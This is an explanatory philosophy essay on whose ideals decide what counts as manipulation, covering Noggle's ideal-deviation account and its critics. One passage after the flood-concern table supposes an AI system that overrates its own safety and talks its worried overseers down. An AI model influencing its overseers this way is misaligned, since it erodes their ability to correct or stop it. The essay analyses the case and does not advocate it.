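# Whose ideals decide what counts as manipulation: the influencer's, the target's or an objective standard

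## What does it mean to call manipulation a push away from an ideal?

For moral philosophers, manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The stock example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago sets out to ruin his general, Othello, by making him believe that Desdemona, Othello's wife, is having an affair with the lieutenant Cassio. He drops hints and asks leading questions. He arranges for Desdemona's handkerchief to turn up in Cassio's possession, and Othello, who by then sees guilt everywhere, takes it for proof. Iago then works on Othello's anger and jealousy until Othello kills Desdemona, without ever forcing him to do it or giving him a good reason to.

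Hardly anyone doubts that Iago manipulates Othello. Philosophers agree much less about what makes it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their answers into rough families: manipulators bypass or undermine reason, or they apply pressure that stops short of coercion, or they trick people into something faulty. (Some suspect that no definition will work at all, among them Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*.)

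The trickery answer models manipulation on deception. A liar tricks someone into a faulty belief, and on this view people can also be tricked into faulty emotions, such as groundless jealousy or guilt out of proportion to the offence, and into other faulty states of mind. A state of mind is only faulty by some standard, so the view is also called, more exactly, the ideal-deviation account. It holds that to manipulate someone is to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals that govern them.

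If manipulation is a push away from an ideal, it matters whose ideal it is. Here the influencer is the person who influences and the target is the person influenced, whether or not the influence is manipulative. If they disagree about how much fear a situation calls for, the same push can move the target away from what one of them thinks is right and towards what the other thinks is right. Whether the push is manipulation then depends on whose opinion counts, if either does.

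### Three levers and their ideals

The philosopher Robert Noggle gave the account its usual form. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) begins with eight cases that all look like manipulation but otherwise have little in common. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her life savings. In another, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he could turn the stones into bread. In a third, a grown man sulks until his friend gives in. In a fourth, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. The swindler lies, but Satan doesn't need to, because Christ already knows he is hungry. So the cases do not all involve deception, and whatever is wrong with deception cannot explain what is wrong with all of them.

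Noggle suggests that in each case one person tries to lead another astray. The manipulator treats the other person as a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, which are set by norms. Manipulative action, in Noggle's words, is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk, a critic of this account, calls it the most influential account of manipulation.

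One of Noggle's ideals is that beliefs should be true, which accounts for the swindler and every other liar. But Iago manipulates largely through facts, or through suggestions that assert nothing, so Noggle needs a further ideal that a person should attend to a belief if, and only if, it is true and relevant to the situation at hand. Someone who introduces red herrings violates the "only if" half, as does someone who buries the one important fact under many unimportant ones. The "if" half makes deliberate omission manipulative too. Noggle's example is a charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for the people who run it.

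On Noggle's account, a person can manipulate someone by leaving out a relevant fact. *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that defends a version of this account, describes two colleagues, Bill and Ben, who are both in line for the same promotion. Bill knows this and Ben does not. Bill talks Ben into resigning by giving him only good reasons, namely that the commute is long, the managers are poor, and now is a sensible time to retrain. The thesis uses the story against the philosopher Claudia Mills, who had defined manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, since Bill offers no bad reasons. On Noggle's account, Bill still acts manipulatively because he withholds a fact that he knows belongs in Ben's deliberation.

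This creates a problem, though, because a campaigner who argues one side and leaves out the other side's best evidence also withholds something she knows is relevant, and Mills thought, reasonably, that people have no general duty to present every consideration for and against. A defender of Noggle could perhaps reply that, unlike Bill, who is counting on Ben never finding out, the campaigner expects her opponents to speak next and so isn't trying to keep their evidence from anyone.

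The ideal for desires is that a person's desires should fit her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. It does not require her to want good things. Conditioning can break that fit because it can produce a desire without going through any belief. Skinner, for example, comes to want to be near the door without ever concluding that he has a reason to be there. Noggle notes that the example would need a different analysis if Skinner had come to think that his lectures were clearer from the doorway. Temptation breaks the fit by making a person want something else more than what she still believes she has most reason to do. Philosophers call this condition akrasia, or weakness of will.

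Noggle has two ideals for emotions, fittingness and salience. An emotion should be fitting, or appropriate, which requires among other things that the beliefs behind it be true. Othello's jealousy might be appropriate if Desdemona were unfaithful, but she isn't. The emotion must also be of the right kind. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some sadness or regret would be appropriate, but Paul, who dislikes Mary and would like Peter to dislike her too, tries to make Peter angry with her instead. He may well do this without giving Peter any false beliefs about why she cancelled, and Noggle still counts it as manipulative.

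Noggle takes the ideal of salience from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions steer attention. Fear, for example, makes a person notice a tornado. When emotions work well, they draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation, and a manipulator can exploit this. Suppose Jill is afraid of losing her job. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up the lay-offs to make her too anxious to stand her ground. The lay-offs may be a real danger and her anxiety about them reasonable, but they have nothing to do with which family to visit.

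In an important footnote, Noggle specifies that to act manipulatively is to try to move someone *further* from the ideal than she already was. Hardly anyone has ideal beliefs, desires or emotions to begin with, so it would be no use to define manipulation as the attempt to make someone less than ideal. A man who is already angrier than he should be can still be manipulated by someone who makes him angrier. Someone who partly calms him down has not manipulated him, even though he is still too angry.

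It follows that whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction it pushes someone, not on the technique it uses. If one person describes starving children to another in vivid detail, so that the other will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight, Noggle counts this as moral persuasion rather than manipulation, however little argument it contains. The same description would be manipulation if the speaker used it to make someone overrate a cause the speaker thinks trivial. This is much of the account's appeal, since any list of forbidden techniques will include many harmless appeals to feeling. But it also means that the account can't separate manipulation from honest counsel unless someone specifies which direction leads toward the ideal.

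### Three answers to whose ideals count

This is not much of a problem for plain falsehoods, but it is for relevance and fittingness, because no procedure settles which facts bear on a decision, and sensible people disagree about whether an insult calls for anger or mere annoyance. Noggle lists three ways of dealing with this, and most of the later argument is about which to choose.

- On the **influencer's reading**, the ideal is what the influencer takes to be ideal for the target.
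- On the **target's reading**, it is what the target takes to be ideal for herself.
- On the **objective reading**, it is what is in fact true, relevant, reasonable or fitting, whatever either of them thinks.

Noggle chooses the influencer's reading, mainly because it keeps manipulation parallel to lying and lets people know when they are manipulating someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mills takes the same side, and the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion include the influencer's reading. Jason Hanna argues for an objective standard, and the encyclopedia places the legal scholar Cass Sunstein near that position. Anne Barnhill, who works on the ethics of influence, suggests that the word's ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. The encyclopedia names no one who defends the target's reading.

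In *Othello*, Iago's conduct counts as manipulation on all three readings. Iago believes that Desdemona is faithful, she is faithful, and Othello, if asked before Iago influenced him, would not have wanted to suspect a faithful wife. The play therefore supports the ideal-deviation account in general but gives no reason to prefer one version of it. Choosing between the versions requires cases in which the influencer's view, the target's view and the facts do not all match.

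Noggle has since recast manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). The choice of reading remains, since one can still ask whose standards determine what counts as a mistake.

### Who judges, and what the judgement is about

The three readings differ over whose judgement fixes the ideal, which is a separate question from whether the ideal itself refers to the target's values. So the readings can't be ranked by how much they respect the target, and the influencer's reading need not ignore what the target cares about.

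The ideal for desires says that the target's desires should fit her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do, and it says this on every reading, including the influencer's. Suppose Satan sincerely thinks that fasting is foolish and that a hungry man ought to eat. He is then nudging Christ towards what he considers the sensible course, but he is still tempting him, because he knows Christ believes he should fast and is trying to make Christ's strongest desire conflict with that belief. The influencer's reading therefore depends on what Satan thinks about Christ's state of mind, not on what Satan would do in Christ's place.

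So even on the influencer's reading, it can be manipulative to make people want whatever one thinks is good for them. In Noggle's contrasting case, a psychologist provides therapy by using conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do. If she instead conditioned the patient to want a life that only she admired, she would be acting manipulatively. She could, however, first try to change the patient's mind about which life is worth living. If she believed what she said and pressed only considerations she took to be relevant, she would not be manipulating anyone on the influencer's reading, and the patient's desires might then change without conditioning.

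The other ideals depend on the target's values to varying degrees. Truth doesn't depend on them at all. Fittingness does in part, since fear and hope make sense only in someone who wants things to turn out a certain way. A person who doesn't care about her garden, for example, has little reason to dread a frost. Relevance probably falls somewhere between the two, because what bears on a decision depends partly on what the decision is for.

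Noggle describes the general shape of each ideal and then says that the influencer's view of the ideal is the one that counts. This leaves unclear what happens when an influencer rejects that shape. A zealot, for example, may hold that a person's desires should follow the will of God, whatever she believes she has reason to do. If only his view of the ideal counts, her beliefs become irrelevant, and conditioning her to share his desires would not be manipulation. If other things count too, then at least part of the standard isn't his to set. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, finds a closely related ambiguity about whether the influencer's idea of what is ideal for the target has to come from some effort to take on her role. Werner argues that the account needs such a requirement to be plausible and definite enough to apply, and the zealot case seems to support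 this.

### Acting manipulatively and being manipulated

Noggle's definition concerns an attempt. It describes what the influencer does, and is silent on whether it works. Christ does not turn the stones into bread, and on the usual understanding of the story he is not even close to it. Satan has acted manipulatively and Christ has not been manipulated. The reverse can happen too, at least if being manipulated just means ending up further from the ideal through someone else's influence: a friend passes on a frightening rumour that she believes, and her listener is left with a fear that nothing justifies. Noggle treats acting manipulatively as the basic notion. Barnhill's definition, by contrast, speaks of influencing someone "such that she falls short", which sounds like a description of the result. (Barnhill also requires that the shortfall be of a kind that typically, or in the circumstances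 probably, works against the target's interests.)

Some of the disagreement over whose ideals count may arise because people are asking different questions. Someone who wants to know what the influencer is guilty of will naturally look at the influencer's beliefs, while someone who wants to know what has happened to the target will look at the target or at the facts.

Klenk asks whether a manipulator must aim at a faulty state of mind as such, or only at a particular state of mind that is in fact faulty. The swindler wants the woman to believe that he is a police officer, but he surely doesn't care whether that belief is false. He would have no objection to its being true if he could still keep the money. If manipulators had to aim at error for its own sake, there would be very few of them, so the weaker requirement seems right, namely that the influencer tries to bring about a state of mind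 that he himself regards as worse than the target's current one. This also fits the comparison with lying, since a liar tries to get someone to believe something he himself does not believe, and need have no further interest in error.

### A worked example

Noggle says that when Smith makes Jones very angry, whether Smith acted manipulatively depends on three things: how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and how Smith expects his words to change that anger. These are an ideal, a starting point and an end point, so we could put numbers on them.

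Take a woman who lives near a river, and measure her concern about flooding from 0 (none) to 10 (as much as a person can have). She is at 5. Her neighbour, who is about to talk to her, thinks that 3 would be right. She herself suspects that she has been a little complacent and thinks she ought to be at 6. The level that fits the actual danger is 8. Write *s* for where she starts, *t* for where the conversation leaves her and *i* for the ideal. The move from *s* to *t* is a deviation from *i* if it leaves her further away than she was, that is, if

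|*t* − *i*| > |*s* − *i*|.

She starts 2 points from her neighbour's ideal, 1 point from her own and 3 points from the fitting level. The table shows how far she would be from all three after each of four possible conversations.

| She moves from 5 to | Influencer's reading (*i* = 3, starts 2 away) | Target's reading (*i* = 6, starts 1 away) | Objective reading (*i* = 8, starts 3 away) |
|---|---|---|---|
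| 4 | 1 away: no deviation | 2 away: deviation | 4 away: deviation |
| 6 | 3 away: deviation | 0 away: no deviation | 2 away: no deviation |
| 8 | 5 away: deviation | 2 away: deviation | 0 away: no deviation |
| 0 | 3 away: deviation | 6 away: deviation | 8 away: deviation |

If the neighbour reassures her a little, lowering her concern to 4, he moves her closer to what he sincerely thinks right, but further from both her own ideal and the level the river warrants. If for some reason of his own he alarms her slightly, raising her concern to 6, he moves her away from his ideal, but closer to the level the river warrants and exactly to her own ideal. If he raises it to 8, her concern matches the danger, but he has moved her further from his ideal and also from hers, since she is now further above her ideal of 6 than she was below it before.

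With these numbers, every possible move is a deviation on at least one reading. Any increase takes her away from her neighbour's 3, and any decrease takes her away from her own 6 and from the fitting 8. The same is true whenever a person starts out between two rival ideals, because any change moves her away from one of them. So the only way to avoid pushing such a person away from anybody's ideal is to leave her exactly as she is.

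The scale is an illustration made for this text, and it leaves out intention, which is central to Noggle's account. Suppose the neighbour thinks the woman should be at 3 and wrongly believes she is at 2, so he mentions last year's high water to bring her up by a point. She was actually at 5 and goes to 6. In the table this is a move away from his ideal, but he was trying to move her towards it, so he has not acted manipulatively. Or suppose he frightens her up to 9 because he expects her to calm down and settle at 3, his ideal. Noggle still counts the first step as manipulative, because the neighbour intends it to move her away from that ideal. Noggle treats the good intention behind it as relevant to whether the neighbour may do it.

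The same readings apply if the neighbour is an AI system and the woman is one of its overseers, the people with the authority to instruct it, correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct or stop it, without manipulating them out of doing so, and what counts as manipulation depends on the reading. On the influencer's reading, a system that overestimates its own safety could talk worried overseers down to the level of concern it thinks right without manipulating them. The system could use the target's reading to rule this out only if it knew how worried the overseers think they should be. It could use the objective reading only if it knew how much worry the facts justify, which it has misjudged.

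## Can someone who believes their own message manipulate?

On the influencer's reading, someone who believes their own message does not act manipulatively, even if they are badly wrong or use tears, sad music and endless repetition. If they are trying to move the other person towards what they take to be the right beliefs, desires and emotions, they aren't trying to lead that person astray. An AI system that sincerely overrates its own safety therefore does not act manipulatively when it reassures its overseers. Many people find this hard to accept, but Noggle accepts it openly and has two arguments for the reading that leads to it.

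### The parallel with lying

The first argument starts from lying. Whether a person lies depends on what she believes, not on whether her statement is true. Suppose a host wants her guest to stay the night, so she tells him that the last train isn't running, though she believes it is. She has lied even if the line has flooded and there is no train. If another host reads an old timetable in good faith and sends her guest off to a train that no longer exists, nobody would call her a liar.

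Lying is one way of acting manipulatively, so Noggle thinks judgments about lying and manipulative action should agree in cases like these. They wouldn't if the facts fixed the ideal. The second host would have acted manipulatively, even though she only told her guest something she thought was true and relevant. The first host would not have, even though she set out to trick her guest, because he ended up with a true belief. Noggle finds both kinds of result counterintuitive and concludes that, for beliefs, the influencer's own view must be the standard. He then extends this to desires and emotions by symmetry.

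The argument works well for the two hosts, but it depends on taking lying as the model. Misleading is as closely related to manipulation as lying is, and people can mislead by accident, as the second host did. If Noggle had started from misleading, much the same steps would have led to a standard set by the facts. Lying is the better model for working out what the influencer has done wrong, but misleading is better for working out what has happened to the guest. The argument gives no reason to think that a person has been manipulated only when somebody meant to lead her astray.

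Extending the standard to desires and emotions is harder to justify. Perhaps lying depends on the speaker's beliefs because anyone who asserts something vouches for it. Noggle discusses a version of this idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who holds that people who make assertions implicitly promise to assert only what they believe. But nobody vouches for anything by sulking or playing a sad song, and Noggle grants that people in general have made no implicit promise not to manipulate each other, though he thinks such a promise comes with friendship and other relationships built on trust. So the speaker's beliefs may be decisive for lies for a reason that doesn't apply to the other cases, and then symmetry alone doesn't justify applying the same standard to them.

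### Can the influencer tell?

The second argument starts from Noggle's view that it makes little sense to forbid people to do something when they can't tell whether they are doing it. An influencer may not know what the other person takes to be ideal, and may well be wrong about what is really true, relevant or appropriate. She can be certain only of her own view of that person's ideal. Under any other standard, people would often manipulate without knowing it, whereas if the influencer's view sets the standard, she, at least, can always tell whether she is manipulating.

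But people accept many rules that they sometimes break without knowing it. A cook who serves nuts to a guest with an allergy breaks a sensible rule against serving people food that will make them ill. If the guest never mentioned the allergy, others will excuse the cook but expect her to ask next time. A rule against manipulation could work the same way, with excuses for influencers who couldn't have known better and a duty to find out. So the argument seems to show only when it is fair to blame someone for manipulating, which is less than Noggle wants from it.

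Influencers also probably can't always tell whether they are being manipulative. Noggle's entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Kate Manne. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. She isn't consciously trying to make them feel guilty, yet her giving looks very much like a manipulative attempt to do just that. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while they consciously intend not to. One can deny that Joan is manipulative, but if she is, she would be unaware of it.

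Other people are usually even less able to tell whether someone has acted manipulatively because, Noggle says, they have to get inside that person's head. He concludes that it is better to teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to set up a system of blame and punishment. He suspects that this is partly why the law forbids so few kinds of manipulation apart from fraud and perjury. Friends and relatives are the most likely to know, and they usually have better ways of responding than blame.

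*Manipulation and Influence* takes a more hopeful view of whether observers can judge a speaker's sincerity. It gives the example of a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the world is about to end, sells emergency rations and weapons on the same programme, and has grown rich. She may say she believes her message, but observers can weigh that claim against her financial interest, much as they can weigh a man's denial that he is racist against his avoidance of people of other races. They may still be wrong, as with most judgements about other people's intentions.

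### One technique, two verdicts

Whatever the weaknesses of the two arguments, the influencer's reading explains how the same technique can be manipulative on one occasion and harmless on another. The clearest case is conditioning. A therapist conditions a patient to lose his taste for drink because she believes he thinks he ought to stop. A sect conditions a new member to lose her wish to see her family, knowing that she thinks she ought to see them. The procedures could be identical, but Noggle would call the first behaviour therapy and the second brainwashing, because of where each influencer thinks the procedure is leading the person. Similarly, someone who brings up a fact may be giving a useful reminder or introducing a red herring, depending on whether she thinks the fact is relevant.

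Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden from its target, so secrecy can't distinguish it from other kinds of influence. A person can know that someone is tempting him or playing on his feelings and still give in.

The reading also covers cases in which the target is pleased. Noggle adapts one from an anonymous referee. Two people at a dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One is a chemist who tends to think aloud about work, which annoys the person they are both courting. The rival mentions a new finding in chemistry to set this off. The chemist may be grateful for the information and think it highly relevant, but the rival thinks the courtship is what matters for the chemist just then, and is trying to distract the chemist from it. Noggle counts this as manipulative, and most people would probably agree.

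### Reasons the influencer accepts

Claudia Mills and Keith Dowding also tie the standard to what the influencer accepts, though not quite as Noggle does. In Mills's 1995 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and "knows these to be bad reasons". Since a person can only know what is true, the definition, read strictly, requires both that the reasons are bad and that the manipulator is aware of it. Someone who pushes an argument he wrongly believes to be worthless would be acting manipulatively on Noggle's account, just as the first host lied, but not on this reading of Mills's.

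Noggle takes Mills to be concerned only with reasons the manipulator thinks are bad, and this may be all that Mills meant. For Noggle, the important difference between their accounts is over manipulators who offer no reasons at all. He thinks a definition in terms of bad reasons can't cover them.

Dowding sets out conditions for ideal persuasion in a deliberative democracy rather than defining manipulation directly. According to the encyclopedia, these conditions forbid persuaders from appealing to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. The condition about emotions looks stricter than anything in Noggle. Suppose a politician without children wants parents to worry about an unsafe school building. He thinks worry is right for them but doesn't feel it himself. On Noggle's account he isn't manipulating anybody, but Dowding's condition, taken literally, forbids him from appealing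 to their worry. If "share" only means "endorse", the two agree.

A sincere racist can meet all of these conditions. He accepts his own reasons, and he feels the fear he is spreading.

### The racist, the advertiser and the sulker

Noggle himself raises the case of a racist who tries to stir up racial fears. The racist may believe that anyone in his listeners' position ought to be afraid. If so, he is trying to lead them to what he considers the right emotion, and on Noggle's account nobody can accuse him of acting manipulatively.

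The philosopher Gillian Brock put a second case to Noggle as a counterexample: a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion. Such an advertiser might promote a car with images of youth and sex appeal, believing that the car will bring its owner both. Noggle answers that the advertiser's sincerity makes his influence non-manipulative, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying.

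The third case is the sulker. Hansel wants Chinese food for dinner and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed that taking turns is fair, and last time they went where Hansel wanted, but he sulks anyway. Gretel already knows what he would like, so he needn't be trying to change what she believes. He is playing on her sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than he thinks it deserves, and this is manipulative. Now suppose Hansel sincerely believes his wishes matter more than hers, whoever's turn it is. Noggle suggests that many children and some adults think this way. This Hansel isn't acting manipulatively, because he wants Gretel to give his wishes the weight he thinks they deserve.

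In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle remarks that a theory would be counterintuitive if it implied that children can't act manipulatively. On his own account, a child who knows that it is his sister's turn can still sulk manipulatively. But the account also implies that the more self-centred a child is, the less manipulative his sulking is, which few parents would believe.

### Other vices

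Noggle replies that manipulation is not the only vice, so people can still condemn the racist for racism and the sulker for selfishness. He adds that a sincere racist might even be worse than a "pretend" racist who stirs up the same fears without sharing them, because the sincere one holds the pernicious beliefs. The remedies also differ, with refutation and education for racism and attempts to bring out some altruism for selfishness.

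This is a good answer to the complaint that the influencer's reading excuses these people. There are worse things to call someone than a manipulator, and it is useful to distinguish a man who believes his racist stories from one who tells them only because they serve his purposes.

But the complaint may be about what the racist does to his listeners. Suppose two racists have exactly the same beliefs. One sets out what he takes to be the evidence, once, and answers questions about it. The other tells lurid stories to anxious people late at night, week after week, until they are afraid of their neighbours. Since both are racists, racism can't explain what is wrong with only the second man's conduct. Noggle allows that a sincere counsellor can be pushy or cruel, or can fail to respect other people's right to reject her counsel. But those faults don't quite describe the storyteller, who may be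 gentle and whose listeners may look forward to his visits. Many people would say that he manipulates them, and Noggle hasn't shown that these people are wrong, only that there are other things to say against him.

The advertiser is an even harder case for Noggle, because he has no other obvious vice except credulity, which is a minor fault at most. Noggle says that some advertising practices may be immoral without being manipulative, and doubts that many such advertisers exist. The comparison with the flat-earther doesn't settle the matter either, because the flat-earther asserts things, while Brock's example was about persuasion by non-rational means.

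Even so, anyone who thinks the sincere advertiser is a manipulator has to explain why. Using a non-rational method can't be enough, because then someone who vividly describes starving children in a good cause would be a manipulator too. The explanation has to appeal to something other than the advertiser's own view, such as the facts about the car or the viewers' own ideas of a good reason to buy one. Jason Hanna, who wants an objective standard, appeals to something like the facts. Noggle's reply is therefore stronger than it first looks, because he can ask his critics to defend one of these other standards, and both have difficulties of their own.

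Separating acting manipulatively from being manipulated removes some of the disagreement. Noggle's definition covers only the first, which leaves open what to say about the racist's listener, who is now afraid of harmless people. Perhaps a person has been manipulated only if someone acted manipulatively towards her and succeeded, in which case the listener hasn't been. Or perhaps it is enough that someone else's influence has left her further from the ideal, in which case she has been manipulated although nobody acted manipulatively. That sounds odd, but people accept the same thing about beliefs. Someone who trusts the flat-earther is misinformed, although nobody has lied to her. English has no equally neutral word for a person who has acquired a groundless fear from someone who sincerely feels it, and "manipulated" may be the nearest. But the word would then also apply to anyone who has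 believed a false rumour from someone who thought it was true.

This helps Noggle with the case of the racist, which is persuasive largely because of the state the racist's listeners are in. It doesn't help him explain the difference between the two racists, because their listeners may end up equally afraid.

### How much does a sincere influencer have to believe?

Sincere influencers are also rarer than they seem. Someone can believe his message and still mislead people to get them to accept it, and Noggle's definition applies to every belief, desire and emotion he tries to bring about. A racist who invents an assault to spread a fear he thinks is justified has still lied about the assault. An advertiser who thinks a car is excellent is still insincere if he suggests that it will make buyers younger, which he doesn't believe. And if Hansel believes he deserves the attention but pretends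 to be more upset than he is, he is trying to give Gretel a false belief about how he feels.

*Manipulation and Influence* uses this point to defend the influencer's reading against Hanna's example of a sincere cult leader, who recruits people by the usual methods of cults and believes that these methods help them see the truth. One such method is love bombing, in which members overwhelm a newcomer with deliberately exaggerated affection. A leader who knowingly has his followers do this acts manipulatively even if he believes every word of the doctrine, because he intends the newcomer to overestimate how much they care for her.

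That seems right. The thesis goes on to treat all intentional conditioning as manipulative, even when the person using it is sincere. This seems too strong, because the therapist intentionally uses conditioning to bring the patient's desires into line with what he already believes. The defence also doesn't cover everyone. A racist can be sincere, telling only stories he believes and showing only fear he feels.

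Some people neither believe nor disbelieve their message. *Manipulation and Influence* describes a waiter in a busy restaurant who tells a customer that the vegetable soup is suitable for vegans, though it contains butter. He doesn't know whether it is suitable, and he wants to get to the next table. The waiter fits only one of Noggle's two descriptions of lying. He asserts something he does not believe, but he isn't trying to make the customer believe something he takes to be false. The thesis therefore amends the account to say that people act manipulatively if they intentionally influence someone without intending to keep her from falling short of an ideal.

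Under the amendment, the waiter counts as a manipulator. Taken literally, it also covers a man who asks his neighbours to turn their music down while thinking only about his sleep. It does not change how the sincere racist is classified, because he intends his listeners to have the right emotions.

### Taking the target's point of view

Influencers can also have strange ideas about what an ideal is. *Manipulation and Influence* imagines a Casanova who thinks that people should believe whatever makes them attractive to the person they are pursuing. When a friend is in love with someone devout, Casanova talks the friend into that person's religion, whether or not Casanova thinks it is true. By his own standards, he has improved his friend's beliefs. The thesis responds that the general standards are the same for everybody, and the influencer's view matters only for how they apply. Beliefs should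 be true, whatever Casanova thinks they are for, so if he thinks the religion is false, he is manipulating his friend. The same answer would apply to a zealot who wants people's desires to follow God's will.

On this version the influencer no longer decides what kind of thing an ideal is, but he still decides what it requires of a particular person. Werner questions whether the influencer can decide this from any point of view he likes. Werner credits Noggle's approach with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality, but holds that it leaves open how far influencers must first identify with the people they influence. He concludes that the approach can't both treat the validity of the influencer's view as irrelevant and provide an identification requirement that makes the account plausible and definite enough.

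The therapist example shows why such a requirement is tempting. Suppose the patient came to her about his insomnia and sees nothing wrong with having a drink, and she never asked him about his drinking. She has given him a desire that goes against his judgement, but on the influencer's reading this is still therapy because she assumed he agreed with her.

One remedy would be to require the therapist to make an honest effort to see things from the patient's side. She can tell whether she has made the effort, so this requirement preserves the advantage Noggle claimed for his reading. But it weakens the parallel with lying, since a person who never checks her facts may be careless without being a liar. The therapist could also easily make the effort badly, by imagining herself in the patient's position but with her own opinion of alcohol, and think she had taken his point of view.

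A stricter remedy would be to require that she be right about what the patient believes he has reason to do. Whether she acted manipulatively would then depend on his actual beliefs, not her opinion of them. She could be wrong about them through no fault of her own, so she couldn't always tell whether she was manipulating him. An influencer would need to know something about the target's values, which Noggle's reading seemed to make unnecessary. If Werner is right that the account can't ignore validity, then honest effort alone is probably not enough, and the influencer needs at least some of this knowledge.

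Neither remedy helps much with the case of the racist. He may know his listeners intimately, including that they love their families and want to live in peace, and he may imagine quite accurately how the world looks to them. He will still think they ought to be afraid, because he is wrong about the danger, and sympathy with his listeners won't correct that. To count him as a manipulator, the account would have to include a test of whether his beliefs about the danger are true, or at least reasonable.

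### Whose mistakes?

Noggle's later work defines manipulation in terms of mistakes rather than ideals, and it is not clear that he still judges by the influencer's standard. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, he still defines manipulation as an attempt, which fits the influencer's standard well because what a person is attempting depends on what she thinks she is doing. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) treats it as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. This definition focuses more on what happens to the target, but neither it nor the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the theory specifies whose standard determines what counts as a mistake.

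Two things suggest that his view may have changed. First, in the book, Noggle traces the presumptive wrongness of manipulation to the badness of the mistakes it leads people to make. This explanation works best if the mistake is real. The guest who stayed the night because his host lied about the train made no mistake about the train, and if manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, it is harder to say what was bad about deceiving him. (Noggle could perhaps answer that trying to cause something bad is bad even if one fails.) Second, his 1996 case for the influencer's reading rested on the influencer's intention to lead the target astray, but in the encyclopedia he writes that Manne and the philosopher Marcia Baron offer "compelling reasons" to think it too strong to require that intention.

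This isn't conclusive, because an encyclopedia entry has to be fair to everyone's views, and Noggle still lists his 1996 paper there among the works that judge by the influencer's ideals and hasn't withdrawn it. The answer matters most for the sincere racist. If a mistake is whatever the influencer regards as one, he is still not a manipulator. If it has to be a real error, he has caused his listeners to make one, and he is a manipulator unless manipulation also requires that he meant them to.

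## Could the target's own ideals be the standard?

Critics who think the sincere racist manipulates his listeners need a standard other than his own opinion, and the listeners' opinion is an obvious candidate. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it moves a person away from her own ideal of how she should think and feel.

Using the target's ideals as the standard seems to give a better verdict on the therapist who never asked her insomniac patient about his drinking. Her assumption that he agreed with her clears her of manipulation if the influencer's ideals are the standard, but not if the target's are.

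*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses a similar example from the debate about free will, in which a man called Carl has committed himself to eating no snacks for six months. About once a day a manipulator gives him an urge to snack, and he gives in about one time in twenty. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses the case to ask whether Carl is responsible for what he eats. But suppose the urges come from a snack company's subliminal messages, and the company knows nothing about Carl and sincerely thinks that people should snack whenever they like. The company hardly seems to be trying to lead Carl astray, yet he has clearly ended up further from where he thinks he should be.

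According to *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with the choices of outsiders, who probably know less about those lives. This argument is meant to explain why manipulation is wrong, but it also gives a general reason to let people set their own ideals, at least for what they want and care about. It gives much weaker support for letting them set the ideals for their beliefs about, say, a river, since a hydrologist may understand the river far better than the people who live beside it.

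### Near relatives

Hardly anyone seems to defend the simple view that the target's own ideals are the standard, but some accounts reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy come close. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it. In the same year Vance Kasten wrote that manipulation occurs when someone misleads a person into doing something different in kind from what she intends to do. Gregory Whitfield (2020) says that a manipulator tries to make another person want or do something other than what he takes her will to be, using methods that let him deny that he is doing so.

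All three compare the influence with what the target wants or intends, and also require some kind of deception or concealment. Without that requirement, they would count some ordinary requests as manipulation. A woman who asks her brother to lend her his car on the day he meant to go fishing is trying to get him to do something other than what he intends, but nobody would call that manipulation.

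### What the influencer can find out

Noggle objects that an influencer may not know what the other person takes to be ideal. This isn't very serious between friends, since they can ask, but it is more serious for someone who addresses a million strangers whose views differ.

A defender could say instead that an influencer acts manipulatively when he tries to move someone away from what he *believes* is her own ideal. He can then always tell whether he is acting manipulatively. This definition is close to the role-taking that Werner discusses. It also separates what the influencer does from what happens to the target, so the snack company doesn't act manipulatively, because it has no beliefs about Carl's ideals, but Carl may still have been manipulated.

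A harder problem is that the target often has no relevant ideal. Most people who live near a river have never formed a view about how worried they ought to be about flooding. If asked, they will come up with an answer, but it may well depend on who asks and how. A neighbour who says "You're not one of those people who panic, are you?" has helped to set the standard for whether his next remark counts as manipulative.

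### Arguing with people who disagree

*Manipulation and Influence* makes a different objection, that judging by the target's ideals turns sincere disagreement into manipulation. Anyone who tries to convince people of something they consider false is trying to move them away from what they take to be the right belief, whether or not the speaker believes it. A Christian and an atheist who argued about religion would therefore be manipulating each other.

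The defender can reply that people have standards as well as opinions. The atheist thinks there is no God, but presumably he also thinks he should change his mind if given a good enough reason. If his standards set the ideal, rather than the opinions he has reached by them so far, an honest argument doesn't push him away from that ideal.

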